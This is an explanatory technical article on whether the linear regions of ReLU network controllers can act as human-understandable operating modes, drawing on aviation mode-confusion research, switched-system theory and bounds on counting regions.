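# Linear regions of ReLU network controllers as candidate operating modes

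## What is a linear region, and what is an operating mode?

A linear region is a piece of a neural network's input space on which the network computes a single linear rule. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are widely used, divide their input space into many such regions. When a ReLU network controls a machine, such as a walking robot or a car, it applies one simple control rule in one region and another rule in the next. Aircraft designers have long called a machine's different ways of behaving its modes, and operators learn them by name. The regions of a ReLU network therefore look like a ready-made list of modes for a controller that is otherwise hard to interpret. Whether they can serve as modes depends on exactly what a region is and what people need a mode to be.

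### Controllers, ReLUs and affine laws

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine and sends commands back. Cruise control, for example, reads a car's speed and sets the throttle. The throttle changes the speed, which changes the next throttle command. Engineers call the controller and the machine together the closed loop. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to control a machine by trial and error, the controller is called the policy.

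A ReLU adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result z if z is positive and zero otherwise: max(0, z). Suppose that a very simple cruise control has two of them. Its input is the shortfall e, the target speed minus the actual speed in metres per second, and its throttle command in per cent is

u = 15 · max(0, e) − 10 · max(0, e − 2).

When the car is going faster than the target, e is negative, both units are off and the throttle stays closed. When e is between 0 and 2, only the first unit is on, so u = 15e. When e is 2 or more, both units are on and u = 5e + 20. Each of these three rules is an affine law, of the form u = Kx + c with a fixed gain K and a fixed offset c. The regions are called "linear regions" because, although a linear rule strictly speaking has no offset, researchers usually call affine rules "linear" for convenience, as Cohan, Rolnick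 and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. Cohan and colleagues write it as a string of binary digits, with 0 for a unit whose weighted sum is negative and 1 otherwise. The toy cruise control has the patterns 00, 10 and 11. The pattern 01 never occurs, because a shortfall above 2 is also above 0.

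Larger networks work the same way. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so nothing nonlinear remains and the layers collapse into one matrix and one offset. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and an output matrix W₃, the gain is

K = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The offset c comes out of the same calculation. A unit switches where its weighted sum crosses zero, and for a given pattern in the earlier layers that boundary is flat. The inputs that share a pattern therefore fill a flat-sided body, a polyhedron, which is why the whole network counts as piecewise affine.

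An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, while a linear region, in the strict sense, is a largest connected piece on which one affine law holds. The distinction matters because a controller can have different numbers of each. Suppose an engineer adds two more units to the cruise control, both computing max(0, e − 5), with weights +1 and −1. They cancel, so the throttle command is the same as before at every speed. But the activation pattern now changes at a shortfall of 5, so the controller has four activation regions instead of three, while the number of linear regions is still three.

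A hybrid automaton describes a system that mixes smooth motion with sudden switches. It has a finite set of discrete states, each with its own continuous dynamics, and rules for switching between them. A thermostat, for example, has two states, heating and idle. While it is idle, the room cools along one curve until it reaches 19 °C, and the thermostat switches to heating. The room then warms along another curve until it reaches 21 °C, and the thermostat switches back. A ReLU controller can be described the same way, because the closed loop follows a different equation of motion in each linear region and switches at the boundaries.

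### What a mode is to a pilot

Aviation researchers define a mode by what the machine does. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, call it the system's "manner of behavior". They say a machine is in only one mode at a time, but a complex system has several subsystems with their own modes, so its full status is a list of all the active ones. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, use a similar definition from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a mode is a mutually exclusive set of system behaviours. The flight guidance system they study compares where an aircraft is with where it should be and calculates how to correct the difference. It has five lateral modes, which control roll and include Heading Hold and Navigation, and six vertical modes, which control pitch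 and include Altitude Hold and Vertical Speed.

Modes give operators flexibility, but operators have to keep track of which mode is active. Joshi and colleagues describe mode confusion as occurring when the crew act on a mistaken belief about which mode they are in. It can also occur when the crew know the mode's name but misunderstand what the automation does in it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 1999 Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in which 73% said they had at some time accidentally selected a wrong mode, and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

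The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, and described the sequence of events in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode, flight level change speed, to bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, the autopilot began a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle, the system that manages engine thrust, into a mode named HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. Three crew members were in a position to see the change, but none noticed it, and the speed kept falling. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100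 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

HOLD had a sensible purpose. Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's operational factors group on the accident, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily, whereas the newer system detects the pilot's adjustment and lets it override the automatic setting. The NTSB's probable causes included the unintended loss of automatic speed control, but also the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing. It listed fatigue as a contributing factor. It also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, "increased the likelihood of mode error".

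The skill that failed on that approach is called mode awareness. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define it as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of automated systems. They asked twenty airline pilots to fly a simulated mission full of events that tested this ability. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, and only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly. One of those four said afterwards that he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Some other pilots could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing but had failed to use that knowledge during the flight. These professionals had trouble even though designers had named, documented and displayed the modes, and a division of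 behaviour that nobody designed for human use starts without those aids.

### Why regions look like modes

Part of the appeal of treating linear regions as operating modes comes from the word "mode". Control theorists routinely call the discrete states of a switched system its "modes", and a ReLU controller in closed loop is formally a switched system. Pilots use the same word for something they select, read off a panel and reason with. Here, "mode" means an operating mode, which is a way of behaving that a person can name, recognise and use to predict what the machine will do. Modes in the control theorists' sense are called "discrete states".

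Aircraft modes traditionally have control laws attached, as linear regions do. In the system that Joshi and colleagues analysed, each lateral or vertical mode has one or more laws that generate its guidance commands, and the mode logic determines which laws are active. A linear region has exactly one law, and the network's weights determine where it applies. Cohan and colleagues draw a similar connection to gain scheduling, a standard technique in which engineers prepare different controller settings for different conditions and change between them as conditions change. Since engineers build piecewise affine controllers on purpose, it is reasonable to hope that the pieces of one produced unintentionally by training also make some engineering sense.

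Each operating mode in a cockpit has its own control law because designers first decided that tasks such as holding an altitude and descending at a fixed rate were different, and then wrote a law for each. It does not follow that every linear region with its own control law should count as an operating mode.

### Five tests for a candidate mode

A division of a controller's behaviour should pass five tests before anyone offers it to people as a set of operating modes.

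1. There are few enough modes to list.
2. Each one lasts long enough to notice.
3. The machine's behaviour differs between them.
4. A person can predict a switch from what he or she sees.
5. The division survives a change of implementation that leaves the behaviour the same.

This list is a synthesis, and no single work sets it out in this form. Human-factors research directly supports a short list of modes, differences in behaviour between them and predictable switches. The support for a minimum duration is less direct, and the requirement that modes stay the same when the implementation changes is an inference.

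Sarter and Woods advise designers to reduce the number and complexity of modes, though they concede that customers with different needs create pressure in the opposite direction. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, formalize the same demand: the states and events a user must understand and track should be as few as the task allows. The flight guidance system above has eleven lateral and vertical modes, which could form up to thirty pairs, but a pilot learns eleven names and combines them. An activation pattern is also a combination, of units that are on or off, so a large number of regions does not by itself prevent them from serving as modes. But a person could learn the regions this way only if each unit stood for something as easy to grasp as Heading Hold, and nothing in ordinary training encourages this.

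A short list also makes each explanation more widely applicable. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, observe that when a policy has very many linear pieces, each piece covers only a few inputs, so explaining one does little to explain the policy's behavior in other situations. Someone who had studied a thousand regions might still see the controller enter an unfamiliar one on the next run.

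It is harder to say how long a mode must last. Sarter and Woods note that an aircraft's behaviour changes slowly through most of a flight, so pilots can check the mode display when they expect a change instead of watching it continuously. Problems arise in busy phases such as the final approach, when many changes can occur within a very short time. This implies a minimum dwell time, the time a system spends in one region before it crosses into another. It does not give a number, which surely depends on the machine and on how fast its supervisor has to react. Wabartha and Pineau report that a learning agent with a small ReLU policy used about 950 different linear functions in a run of 1,000 steps. If each function were a mode, the mode would change at nearly every step, which is too fast for anyone to follow.

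The requirement that behaviour should differ comes from the definitions of a mode. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, say that modes "represent the different behaviors, or functions, of a given system". When the Asiana autothrottle went into HOLD, it stopped controlling the airspeed, which is a large change in behaviour. The toy cruise control changes much less when its gain drops from 15 to 5. It commands 28.5% throttle at a shortfall of 1.9 metres per second, just before that boundary, and 30.5% at 2.1, just after it, and a passenger would feel nothing in particular. The boundary at zero shortfall is a better candidate for a mode boundary, since the car coasts on one side of it and the engine pulls on the other.

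Predictable switching has the most research behind it. Degani and colleagues identify three main sources of mode problems: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and having difficulty predicting the consequences of the next mode transition. According to Andre and Degani, to anticipate what a machine will do next, a person needs to have an accurate model of its states and transitions, sense the events that trigger a transition, and keep track of the machine's current state.

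Their example is an incident that happened to Degani. He set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, later pressed the gas pedal to drive at 60, and after about ten miles had forgotten the setting. On a downhill exit ramp he lifted his foot, meaning to coast. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and the car surged into an intersection, which was empty. The car had no indicator that the cruise control was engaged, and the switches were in the same position whether it was engaged or only turned on. A driver who knew the design perfectly but didn't remember the last setting could not have told from the controls whether the car would coast or speed up.

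A gearbox in Heymann and Degani's report shows how this requirement can conflict with keeping the list of modes short. The gearbox has eight internal states, with three torque levels in low gear, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes gear with a lever, and the gearbox changes torque level automatically. The driver needs to know only which gear the car is in and which comes next. A display that shows only the three gears is not enough for this, because an upward shift from the two lower torque levels of low gear leads to medium, while one from the highest leads straight to high. The driver therefore needs more than three modes but fewer than eight, and Heymann and Degani sketch an alternative display that splits low gear into two modes.

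*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists six design features that Leveson and her co-workers had linked to mode confusion. One is the indirect mode change, which the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator. Even experts can miss some of these changes. When Joshi and colleagues asked how many ways their flight guidance system could enter its default roll mode, people familiar with the specification found nineteen, and formal analysis found two more. In a ReLU controller, every crossing between regions is an indirect change, because the input alone determines which region applies. A computer can identify the current region exactly and calculate the distance to the nearest boundary, but a person would have to estimate a weighted sum of all the controller's inputs, which ordinary machines don't display.

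The last test is whether the division depends on the controller's behaviour or only on how the controller was built. If a supplier rewrites a cruise control's software and the car drives exactly as before, its owner should not have to learn new modes. The closest support is Heymann and Degani's gearbox example, in which the task determines which distinctions the driver must track and the rest of the machinery stays hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise base their model of the user's expectations on the automation's "blackbox" behaviour, meaning what it does as seen from outside. Activation regions fail the test, because the two cancelling units create a new region without changing any throttle command. Linear regions in the strict sense pass, because they depend only on the function the network computes. A harder case is a replacement network whose commands differ from the old ones by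 amounts too small for any driver to feel. The car would behave the same for every practical purpose, but the boundaries between linear regions could be in completely different places.

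## How does a ReLU controller make the closed loop a switched system?

A switched system has several equations of motion and a rule for choosing which one applies. In some systems the choice depends on the past. The thermostat described earlier, for example, may be heating or idle at 20 °C, depending on what it was doing before. In a review of Daniel Liberzon's *Switching Systems and Control*, Hespanha's simplest model of a hybrid system allows the next discrete state to depend on the current one. Peet's lecture notes define a more restricted kind, state-dependent switching, which divides the state space into regions, each with its own equation. A ReLU controller without memory produces state-dependent switching because the current measurements alone determine the activation pattern.

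### The affine law of one region

Take a network with two hidden layers. From a list of measurements x it computes

z₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), z₂ = ReLU(W₂z₁ + b₂), u = W₃z₂ + b₃,

where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are lists of constants and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Now fix one activation pattern and consider only the inputs that have it. For those inputs, the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ can stand in for the two ReLU layers, as before:

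u = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The terms that contain x give the gain already stated, K = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, and the remaining terms give the offset, c = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃. Extra layers only make the products longer.

This law holds only where the chosen pattern occurs, which requires each unit's weighted sum to be at least zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. For a first-layer unit, the weighted sum is affine in x. For a second-layer unit, it is a row of W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is also affine in x once D₁ is fixed. Each unit therefore contributes a linear inequality, which holds on one side of a flat boundary in the input space. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form the region, which is a polyhedron. If no input satisfies them all, the pattern never occurs.

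Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, turn this derivation into an algorithm that works out the inequalities for one region, then moves on to its neighbours. They find that many of the inequalities are duplicates or follow from others, so a region usually has far fewer faces than the network has units. They also note that the inequality for a later unit depends on the pattern in the earlier layers. The boundary of a second-layer unit is therefore flat within each first-layer region but can bend where it crosses into the next.

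Finding the control law active at a particular moment does not require the matrices. Inside a region, the gain K is the derivative of the command with respect to the input x. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, compute K at a single point inside the region with the automatic differentiation built into ordinary deep-learning software, then subtract Kx from the network's output at that point to get the offset.

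### Adding the machine

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Its state x is the list of quantities, such as positions and speeds, that describe it at one moment. A plant is linear if its state obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. Suppose that the controller measures the whole state. In region i the command is Kᵢx + cᵢ, and substituting it gives

dx/dt = (A + BKᵢ)x + Bcᵢ.

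The closed loop has one affine system per region, the form Jouret and colleagues work with. The network alone determines the regions, but the motion inside each one also depends on the plant.

If the controller receives only a measurement y = Cx instead of the full state x, then KᵢC replaces Kᵢ, and a state belongs to region i when its measurement does. Two states with the same measurement always lie in the same region.

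A digital controller computes a command at fixed intervals. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, model this case with Ax + Bu as the next state, and the same substitution gives one affine update per region. Because the state now moves in steps, it can pass over a thin region without landing in it.

Some plants are piecewise affine, for example a leg that behaves differently when its foot is on the ground. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) observes that the closed loop is then piecewise affine too. Each piece is the overlap of one plant region and one controller region. Their companion paper, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020), warns that identifying all these pieces may be tedious, since the network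 alone can produce a very large number.

With a nonlinear plant, the network's regions stay the same, and the command inside each one is still Kᵢx + cᵢ. But the motion is now dx/dt = f(x, Kᵢx + cᵢ), where f is nonlinear. On a pendulum, for example, gravity pulls in proportion to the sine of the angle, and no affine command can cancel the sine. The closed loop is still a switched system, but none of its pieces is affine, so the exact formulas for affine motion no longer apply.

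One way around this is to approximate the plant with a second ReLU network, which Jouret and colleagues propose as future work. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) starts from a plant dx/dt = f(x) + Gu in which f is already a ReLU network and G is a constant matrix. Adding a ReLU controller to such a plant gives another piecewise affine system. However, conclusions about a fitted model carry over to the real machine only if someone bounds the error. Some of the boundaries will also come from the fit, and there is no reason to expect those to mean anything to an operator.

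### A controller with three units

A small example can show everything at once. The plant has a single state variable and obeys dx/dt = x + u. Left alone, it runs away from zero, like a pencil that has started to tip over, and the further it has gone the faster it goes. The controller has three ReLUs:

u = −2 ReLU(x + 1) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2.

Three units allow eight conceivable patterns. The weighted sums of the first two units are x + 1 and −(x + 1), so one of the two is on and the other off everywhere except at x = −1. The third unit is on only above 1, where the first unit is on as well. That leaves three patterns that fill an interval:

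| Interval | Pattern | Gain K | Offset c | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below −1 | 010 | −2 | 0 | dx/dt = −x |
| x between −1 and 1 | 100 | −2 | 0 | dx/dt = −x |
| x above 1 | 101 | 0 | −2 | dx/dt = x − 2 |

In the last row, for example, the first and third units are on, so the gain is −2 + 2 = 0. The offset terms are −2 · 1 from the first unit, 2 · (−1) from the third, and the constant 2, which add up to −2. The controller pushes back with a force of twice the state's distance from zero until x reaches 1, and with a constant force of 2 beyond that.

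If the system starts at x = 1.9, the law for x above 1 applies, and the state moves slowly towards zero, with an initial velocity of 1.9 − 2 = −0.1. Its distance from 2 grows as 0.1eᵗ, so it reaches x = 1 when eᵗ = 10, after about 2.3 time units. The other law then applies, and the state decays towards the stable fixed point at 0, reaching about 0.05 after three more time units.

If the state starts at 2.1 instead, the same law applies in the same region, but the state moves away from zero, at an initial rate of +0.1. It reaches 3 after 2.3 time units and 12 after 4.6, and it never returns.

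The network has boundaries at −1 and 1. Two units switch at −1, but the gain, the offset and the motion are the same on both sides. Because two units switch there together, an algorithm that explores regions can't simply flip one unit at each face. Vincent and Schwager prove a theorem about which units may have to change together. The controller has three activation regions but only two linear regions in the strict sense, which *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) adopts. A single ReLU is enough to build it, since ReLU(2 − 2x) − 2 gives the same command at every x, and this version has no boundary at −1.

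Such a rewrite does preserve the affine laws themselves. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) proves that if two networks compute the same function around an input, and the input isn't on a boundary of either network, then a matrix built from the gain, the offset and the input is the same for both, even if their architectures differ. The activations of their hidden units can still differ.

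At x = 1 the gain changes from −2 to 0, but the command does not jump. It is −1.98 at x = 0.99 and −2 at x = 1.01, and both laws give the state a velocity of −1 at x = 1. Someone watching the machine would notice nothing special. The boundary marks the point where the command reaches its limit, which an engineer would want to know. But a warning light that came on at x = 1 would not distinguish x = 1.9, from which the system recovers, from x = 2.1, from which it does not.

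The point x = 2 separates recovery from failure. There, the plant's instability exactly balances the controller's constant push, making x = 2 an unstable fixed point: any small disturbance drives the state away from it. The point lies inside one of the network's linear regions, where no unit switches, so a hybrid automaton built from those regions would have no switch at 2. It can't be found from the network alone because it depends on the plant. If the plant were half as unstable, dx/dt = 0.5x + u, the dividing point would move to 4, but the network's activation patterns and region boundaries would stay the same.

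The example shows that a ReLU controller can have a boundary where nothing changes, and that important changes can happen where there is none. Because the example is hand-made, it can't show how often trained controllers behave like this.

### Why the command never jumps

The command does not jump at x = 1, and the same holds at every such crossing in a ReLU network. The function max(0, z) has two pieces, 0 and z, which agree at z = 0. When a unit switches, its output is therefore zero whether it is labelled on or off, so the later layers receive the same numbers and the command is the same. Vincent and Schwager use this fact to let neighbouring regions share their common boundary.

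Switched controllers do not always have this property. Peet gives a gain-scheduling example with gain K₁ while the state is within 1 of zero, K₂ from 1 to 2, and K₃ beyond that. If K₁ were −2 and K₂ were −1, the command would jump from −2 to −1 as the state passed 1. A ReLU network cannot produce such a jump, but it can make the command change very steeply over a narrow strip. This may look like a jump, but the strip always has some width.

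Continuity also restricts how the laws of neighbouring regions can differ. Suppose that two regions meet on the boundary aᵀx = b, where a is a list of numbers giving the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Their commands must agree at every point of the shared face, which is possible only if

K′ − K = vaᵀ and c′ − c = −bv

for some vector v with one entry per command. In the three-unit example, the boundary at 1 has a = 1 and b = 1. The gain rises by 2, so v = 2, and the offset must fall by 2, as it does. When the state has several dimensions, the formula means that the two laws respond identically to movement along the boundary. They differ only in how they respond to movement across it. Shen (2014), in *Robust Non-Zenoness of Piecewise Affine Systems with Applications to Linear Complementarity Systems*, proves the corresponding result for the matrices of a continuous piecewise affine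 system: between any two regions, however far apart, the difference is a sum of such terms, one for each face on a path from one to the other.

If the plant is linear, the velocity dx/dt is also continuous, which rules out sliding modes. A sliding mode can occur when the velocity jumps at a boundary and the equations on both sides push the state towards it, trapping the state there. *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems* (2016) gives Lipschitz continuity as a sufficient condition for excluding sliding modes. This condition means that the velocities at two states never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them, and every continuous piecewise affine system meets it. *Model order reduction of piecewise linear mechanical systems using invariant cones* (2026) uses a similar argument for mechanical systems. The state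 always follows one of the two laws because the difference between them vanishes on the boundary.

Switched systems can also show Zeno behaviour, in which infinitely many switches occur in a finite time. The standard example is an idealised bouncing ball, whose bounces get shorter and shorter until they stop. Shen explains that a continuous piecewise affine system has exactly one trajectory from each starting state, and that earlier work had shown it switches only finitely often in a finite time. Shen adds a single bound on the number of switches that holds for a whole family of such systems under mild conditions. This gives an operator little reassurance, because a finite number of switches can still mean thousands per second.

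A continuous switched system can be unstable even when every region's law is stable on its own. Carmona, Freire and colleagues (2005) show in *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* that this can happen with only two laws. When the equilibrium lies on the boundary between the two regions, two stable laws that join continuously always give a stable system if there are two state variables, but not always if there are three. In each region of the three-variable system, the state spirals inwards while approaching a plane, but the two regions' planes can lie at very different angles. After one stretch in each region, the state can therefore be further from the equilibrium than when it began. So a complete list of regions and their laws, even if every law is stable, may not show how the closed loop behaves in the long run.

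### Controllers outside the exact picture

The derivation requires every unit to be piecewise affine. Jouret and colleagues list several alternatives to the ReLU that qualify. One is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01, so the diagonal matrices contain 0.01 instead of 0. Another is the binary step, which outputs one constant below its threshold and another above. It also produces valid regions, but its output jumps at the threshold, so the continuity argument does not apply to it.

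Smooth units, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the GELU, do not divide the state space into linear regions. Tanh bends gradually between −1 and 1, and the GELU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. A network of such units still has a local gain at every state, namely its derivative, but the gain varies continuously and does not stay fixed within any region. Chen and colleagues mention in their work on piecewise affine plants that other researchers have translated networks of sigmoids, another smooth unit, into hybrid systems. The discrete states of those systems do not come from affine regions.

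A more common obstacle in control is the last step. Motors and valves have limits, and designers often pass the network's output through tanh to keep the command within them. If the hidden units are ReLUs, the activation regions are still there, but the law in each is tanh(Kx + c), which is curved. Jouret and colleagues avoid the problem in a controller for a mobile robot by using a piecewise linear version of tanh in the last layer. Karg and Lucia offer an exact remedy for plain upper and lower limits. They add two ReLU layers that compute

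u_min + ReLU(u_max − u_min − ReLU(u_max − u)).

Clipping leaves any permitted command unchanged and replaces any other command with the nearest limit. The clipped controller is still a ReLU network, with additional boundaries where a command reaches its limit. The boundary at x = 1 in the three-unit example is one of these, because that controller is −2x with a lower limit of −2.

Attention layers, the central component of transformers, are not piecewise affine either, but for a different reason. They compute weights from the input and multiply them by other quantities that also depend on the input. Because of these products, the output generally isn't affine on any region, even if all the other units are ReLUs.

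A recurrent controller carries a memory from one step to the next, so the same measurements can produce different commands. If its units are all ReLUs, the controller is still exactly affine on each region, but the regions divide a larger space whose coordinates are the measurements and the contents of the memory. Most of these coordinates are internal to the network, so an operator who saw every measurement still couldn't tell which region applied. Popular recurrent designs such as the LSTM use smooth units and multiply signals together, and are therefore not piecewise affine.

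Engineers can analyse some of these controllers without using linear regions. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) assumes only that the slope of each activation function stays within fixed limits, for instance between 0 and 1. ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh all satisfy this, so one method of certifying stability applies to all three. GELU's slope goes slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, so it doesn't meet those particular limits.

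## How many linear regions does a network have, and can they be counted?

The first of the five tests requires a list of modes short enough to learn, so the number of regions in a controller matters. The three-unit controller has between two and four, depending on what one counts. Larger networks can have billions. The number of units and layers limits the count, the weights determine the actual number within those limits, and each additional input can multiply it many times.

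### Six definitions

Researchers define linear regions in different ways. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) collects six definitions from earlier papers, no two of them equivalent. Its example is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). This network has three to seven regions, depending on the definition. The last column gives the counts for the three-unit controller from the previous section.

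| Name | What counts as one region | Example network | Three-unit controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 | 4 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but lines, points and other flat sets don't count | 5 | 3 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra with one law each | 4 | 2 |
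| Open connected region | A largest connected piece with one law, without its boundary | 3 | 2 |
| Closed connected region | The same, with its boundary | 3 | 2 |
| Affine region | All inputs with one law, wherever they lie | 3 | 2 |

The example network has only three laws, with outputs 0, −x and −y. The inputs with output −y fill 225 degrees of the plane around the origin. No single convex region can cover that angle, so this area needs two, for a total of four convex regions. The activation patterns divide the same area into three parts, because some units switch there without affecting the output, and this gives five regions. Two more activation regions are the two halves of the line y = 0, where both first-layer units that respond to y are off. Similarly, the three-unit controller has an activation region that is just the point x = −1, where all its units are off.

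The last three definitions give different counts only when the same law holds in separate places. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero in two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants count as two open connected regions but as one closed connected region, because their closures share the origin. They would count as one affine region even if they did not touch.

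The first two definitions depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes, as the fifth test requires. Of these four, the affine region is closest to an operating mode. A pilot who has learned Altitude Hold recognises it at any altitude, and it would be odd to count it as a new mode each time the aircraft returned to it.

For most networks the choice matters less than this example suggests. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, except for special choices of weights, most activation regions have different gains and therefore lie in different linear regions. One exception occurs where a whole layer is off, which makes the output constant and merges many activation regions into one linear region. The counts below are of proper activation regions unless otherwise noted.

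### What the architecture allows

A network with N units has at most 2^N activation regions, because each unit is either on or off and each region has its own pattern of on and off units. For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units each, this upper bound is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Most of those patterns are impossible, as 01 was for the toy cruise control. We can bound how many remain for the first layer alone. With two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line, so the limit is the number of pieces 10 lines can cut a plane into. The first line makes two pieces. It also divides the second line into two parts, each of which splits an existing piece, so the second line adds two pieces. The third line crosses two others and adds three. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 pieces.

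With n inputs, the lines become flat boundaries of dimension n − 1, called hyperplanes. The same argument, adding one hyperplane at a time, shows that m of them make at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

pieces, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m. For 10 lines in a plane this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. If m is no larger than n, the sum is 2^m, so every pattern can occur. One layer reaches the maximum whenever its hyperplanes are in general position, which means that no two are parallel and no more than n meet at a point. Random weights almost always satisfy this condition, so nearly all one-layer networks of a given size have exactly the same number of regions.

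The second layer then divides the regions of the first. Its boundaries are flat within each of the 56 regions, so its 10 units can divide each one into at most 56 smaller regions. The whole network therefore has at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions.

Multiplying in this way can overstate the maximum if an early layer is narrow. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, derive a sharper upper bound from how many independent values each region can pass to the next layer. If the first layer has only three units, they create up to seven regions, and in as many as three of these, only one unit is on. In those regions, the second layer receives a single varying number, so its 10 boundaries are parallel lines, which create at most 11 pieces instead of 56. The sharper bound is therefore 4 × 56 + 3 × 11 = 257, while plain multiplication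 gives 7 × 56 = 392. The two methods give the same bound if the layer of 10 comes first and the layer of three second (392), or if both layers have 10 units (3,136).

Building a network with many regions gives a lower bound on the maximum. In 2014, Guido Montúfar and colleagues built one whose first layer folds the input space. On the interval from 0 to 1, the combination 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has the same value, 0.4, at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. If the next layer receives only this value, every boundary it makes in one half of the interval is mirrored in the other. Five units can split the interval into five pieces, with the value alternately rising and falling from one piece to the next. The example network has 10 units in its first layer, or five per input, which is enough to fold a square into 5 × 5 = 25 cells. The second layer can then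 make its 56 regions in every cell, for a total of 25 × 56 = 1,400.

Serra and colleagues' improved construction makes six folds per input with the same units, as long as each layer has at least three units per input. That raises the number of regions to 36 × 56 = 2,016, so the maximum for this architecture lies between 2,016 and 3,136. For networks with a single input, they find the exact maximum, which is 11 × 11 = 121 regions for two layers of 10 units.

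Every layer can repeat the folding, so the maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width (*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, 2025). However, Serra and colleagues prove that if a network has at least as many inputs as units, a single layer can make more regions than several layers of equal width with the same total number of units.

A recent upper bound uses the number of parameters, meaning all the weights and constants, instead of the widths of the layers. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) is mainly about a different kind of network, but it includes a result for ReLUs. With n inputs, L hidden layers, one output and at most P parameters, the number of regions is at most

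s^L · P^(n⌈L/2⌉), where s = 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/n!

and ⌈L/2⌉ is half the number of layers, rounded up. Only half the depth appears because the weights between two neighbouring layers use up a number of parameters equal to the product of their widths. The network with two layers of 10 has 151 parameters if it has one output, and the bound is about 142,500. That is much looser than 3,136, because it covers every way of dividing 151 parameters between two layers.

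### How many regions networks actually have

Vincent and Schwager ran their algorithm on a network of this shape with random weights and found 166 regions. That is about 5% of the upper bound and less than 12% of the number Montúfar's construction achieves. It is also fewer than the 211 regions that a single layer of 20 units would normally have.

Hanin and Rolnick explain why such low counts are typical. Imagine moving along a straight line through the input space and noting each time a unit switches. A first-layer unit switches at most once. A unit in a later layer can switch many times, but only if its weighted sum keeps rising and falling through zero. For that, the sum must either swing over a wide range or oscillate in a narrow range that happens to include zero. Random weights rarely produce either, and training doesn't easily find them. On average, a unit in a deep layer therefore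 adds about as many regions as one in the first layer. The expected total for N units and n inputs is about the same as for one layer of N units, or roughly

Nⁿ / n!

if N is much larger than n. For 20 units and two inputs, this is 20² / 2 = 200.

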